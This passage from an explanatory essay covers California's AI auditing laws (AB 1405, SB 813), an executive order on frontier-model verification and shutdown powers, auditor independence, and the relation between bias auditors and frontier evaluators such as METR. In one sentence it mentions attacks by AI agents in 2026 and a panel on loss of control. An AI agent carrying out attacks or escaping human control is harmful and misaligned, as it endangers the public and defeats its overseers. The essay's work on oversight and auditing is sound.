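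The enacted law bars an individual from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while the audit is under way, whereas earlier drafts would have barred auditors from working for a client for twelve months after completing an audit. It also prohibits auditors from assigning anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the client during the previous twelve months. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter in one respect, as it requires auditors to promise not to sell the platform related services for a year after the audit.

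AB 1405 also requires every report to state what the auditor couldn't examine and any important gaps in its access, much as Casper and colleagues had proposed. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it. A developer could still insist on approving what the public reads, as OpenAI did with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The independent verification organisations will report each year to the state and the legislature, but those reports will cover their methods, funding and governance. Local Law 144 requires much less of an auditor, but it makes the employer publish the result.

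Registered auditors must list the California laws under which they work. Once the register opens, anyone will be able to count how many firms list both a discrimination law and SB 53. If many do, that would suggest the same skills can serve both kinds of audit, though a large firm might employ a separate team for each.

Accounting firms may find it easiest to enter this market. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards and cover the required subjects. Accounting firms also already have staff who examine internal controls and sign formal statements. If companies buy covered audits mainly to reassure courts and investors, accounting firms, rather than ORCAA or METR, might be the ones to combine bias audits with dangerous-capability evaluations.

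### A plan for catastrophic risk only

Newsom shortened the timetable nine days after signing the laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for the verification organisations' criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the deadline for the register from January 2029 to 1 December 2027, but didn't change the date from which auditors must register. The order also asked for advice on whether to require large frontier developers to host verification organisations in their laboratories. By the time the advice arrived, Anthropic had already voluntarily let in six people from METR.

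The recommendations came out in November 2026. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout the training, development and release of their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. Developers would then no longer control what the state sees, even if the public still saw less.

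The proposals address the pressure on evaluators to please the companies they evaluate. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lost their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. If the state chose the auditor, the auditor would no longer lose its next invitation by reporting candidly. The panel also suggested a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund public computing. The surcharge would raise nothing from evaluators like METR, which take no fees for this work.

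Assigning auditors to companies would help O'Neil too, since the companies with the worst algorithms never hire her. But the report covers only catastrophic risk and, as CalMatters notes, doesn't explore protections against automated discrimination, job losses or harm to children. Its coauthors reply that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to evaluate models for other harms.

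That is plausible for the administrative parts. The state could reuse a licensing office, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for assigning auditors. The tests would carry over less easily, since evaluators would have to learn discrimination law. The argument also assumes that legislators would return to discrimination afterwards. New York City's experience suggests that they would also have to fund an agency to look for violations.

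The panel's scope was narrow even though it had expertise in the other subject. One of its four experts, Alondra Nelson, is a former acting director of the White House science office, which in 2022 issued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Protection from algorithmic discrimination is one of the blueprint's five principles. Another expert, Rob Reich, had advised the US AI Safety Institute. But Newsom's order asked about frontier developers, verification, shutdown and loss of control, and the panel kept to those questions. The order did much to settle the scope, as HireVue did when it chose which use of its software ORCAA would examine.

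Newsom had objected to this approach when he vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, saying that the bill would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. Auditors insist on examining a particular use for much the same reason. The attacks by AI agents in 2026, which the executive order cites, gave him a reason to look at the models themselves.

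The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention auditors. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, still expects more audit rules soon and told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

### Shared bodies

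The US AI Safety Institute Consortium brought both traditions into one organisation. NIST, the government's standards institute, set it up in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including ORCAA, METR and Apollo Research. Its working groups covered risk management and tests of what models can do, among other subjects. Membership shows only that an organisation signed an agreement, so ORCAA and METR may never have worked together.

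Because one government office wrote the consortium's terms, its remit could also shift quickly when the government changed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". Both traditions lost priority under the new agreement.

Evaluators have since formed the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party testers that includes METR and Transluce. Its first standard sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Bias auditors could use the same conditions, since they don't depend on the type of harm being tested, but the forum's best-known members work on frontier models.

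AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded, develops standards for auditing frontier developers but doesn't carry out audits itself. Its scope follows *Frontier AI Auditing*, so it covers severe risks and leaves most questions of discrimination to others.

People in both traditions have proposed oversight of auditors. In 2022, AJL's survey of auditors recommended that governments formalise the evaluation of auditors and perhaps accredit them. Manheim and colleagues want a standing board for a similar reason. Both proposals respond to the worry that anyone can call a cursory check an audit and that clients can choose the cheapest or most lenient auditor.

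SB 813 comes closest to putting this into practice. California's Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies as a verification organisation and when to suspend one. It must convene working groups to help it choose standards, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency should also consult consumer, labour and civil-society groups, among others, "as appropriate". It may give them places in the working groups too, but an organisation like AJL would have to ask for one.
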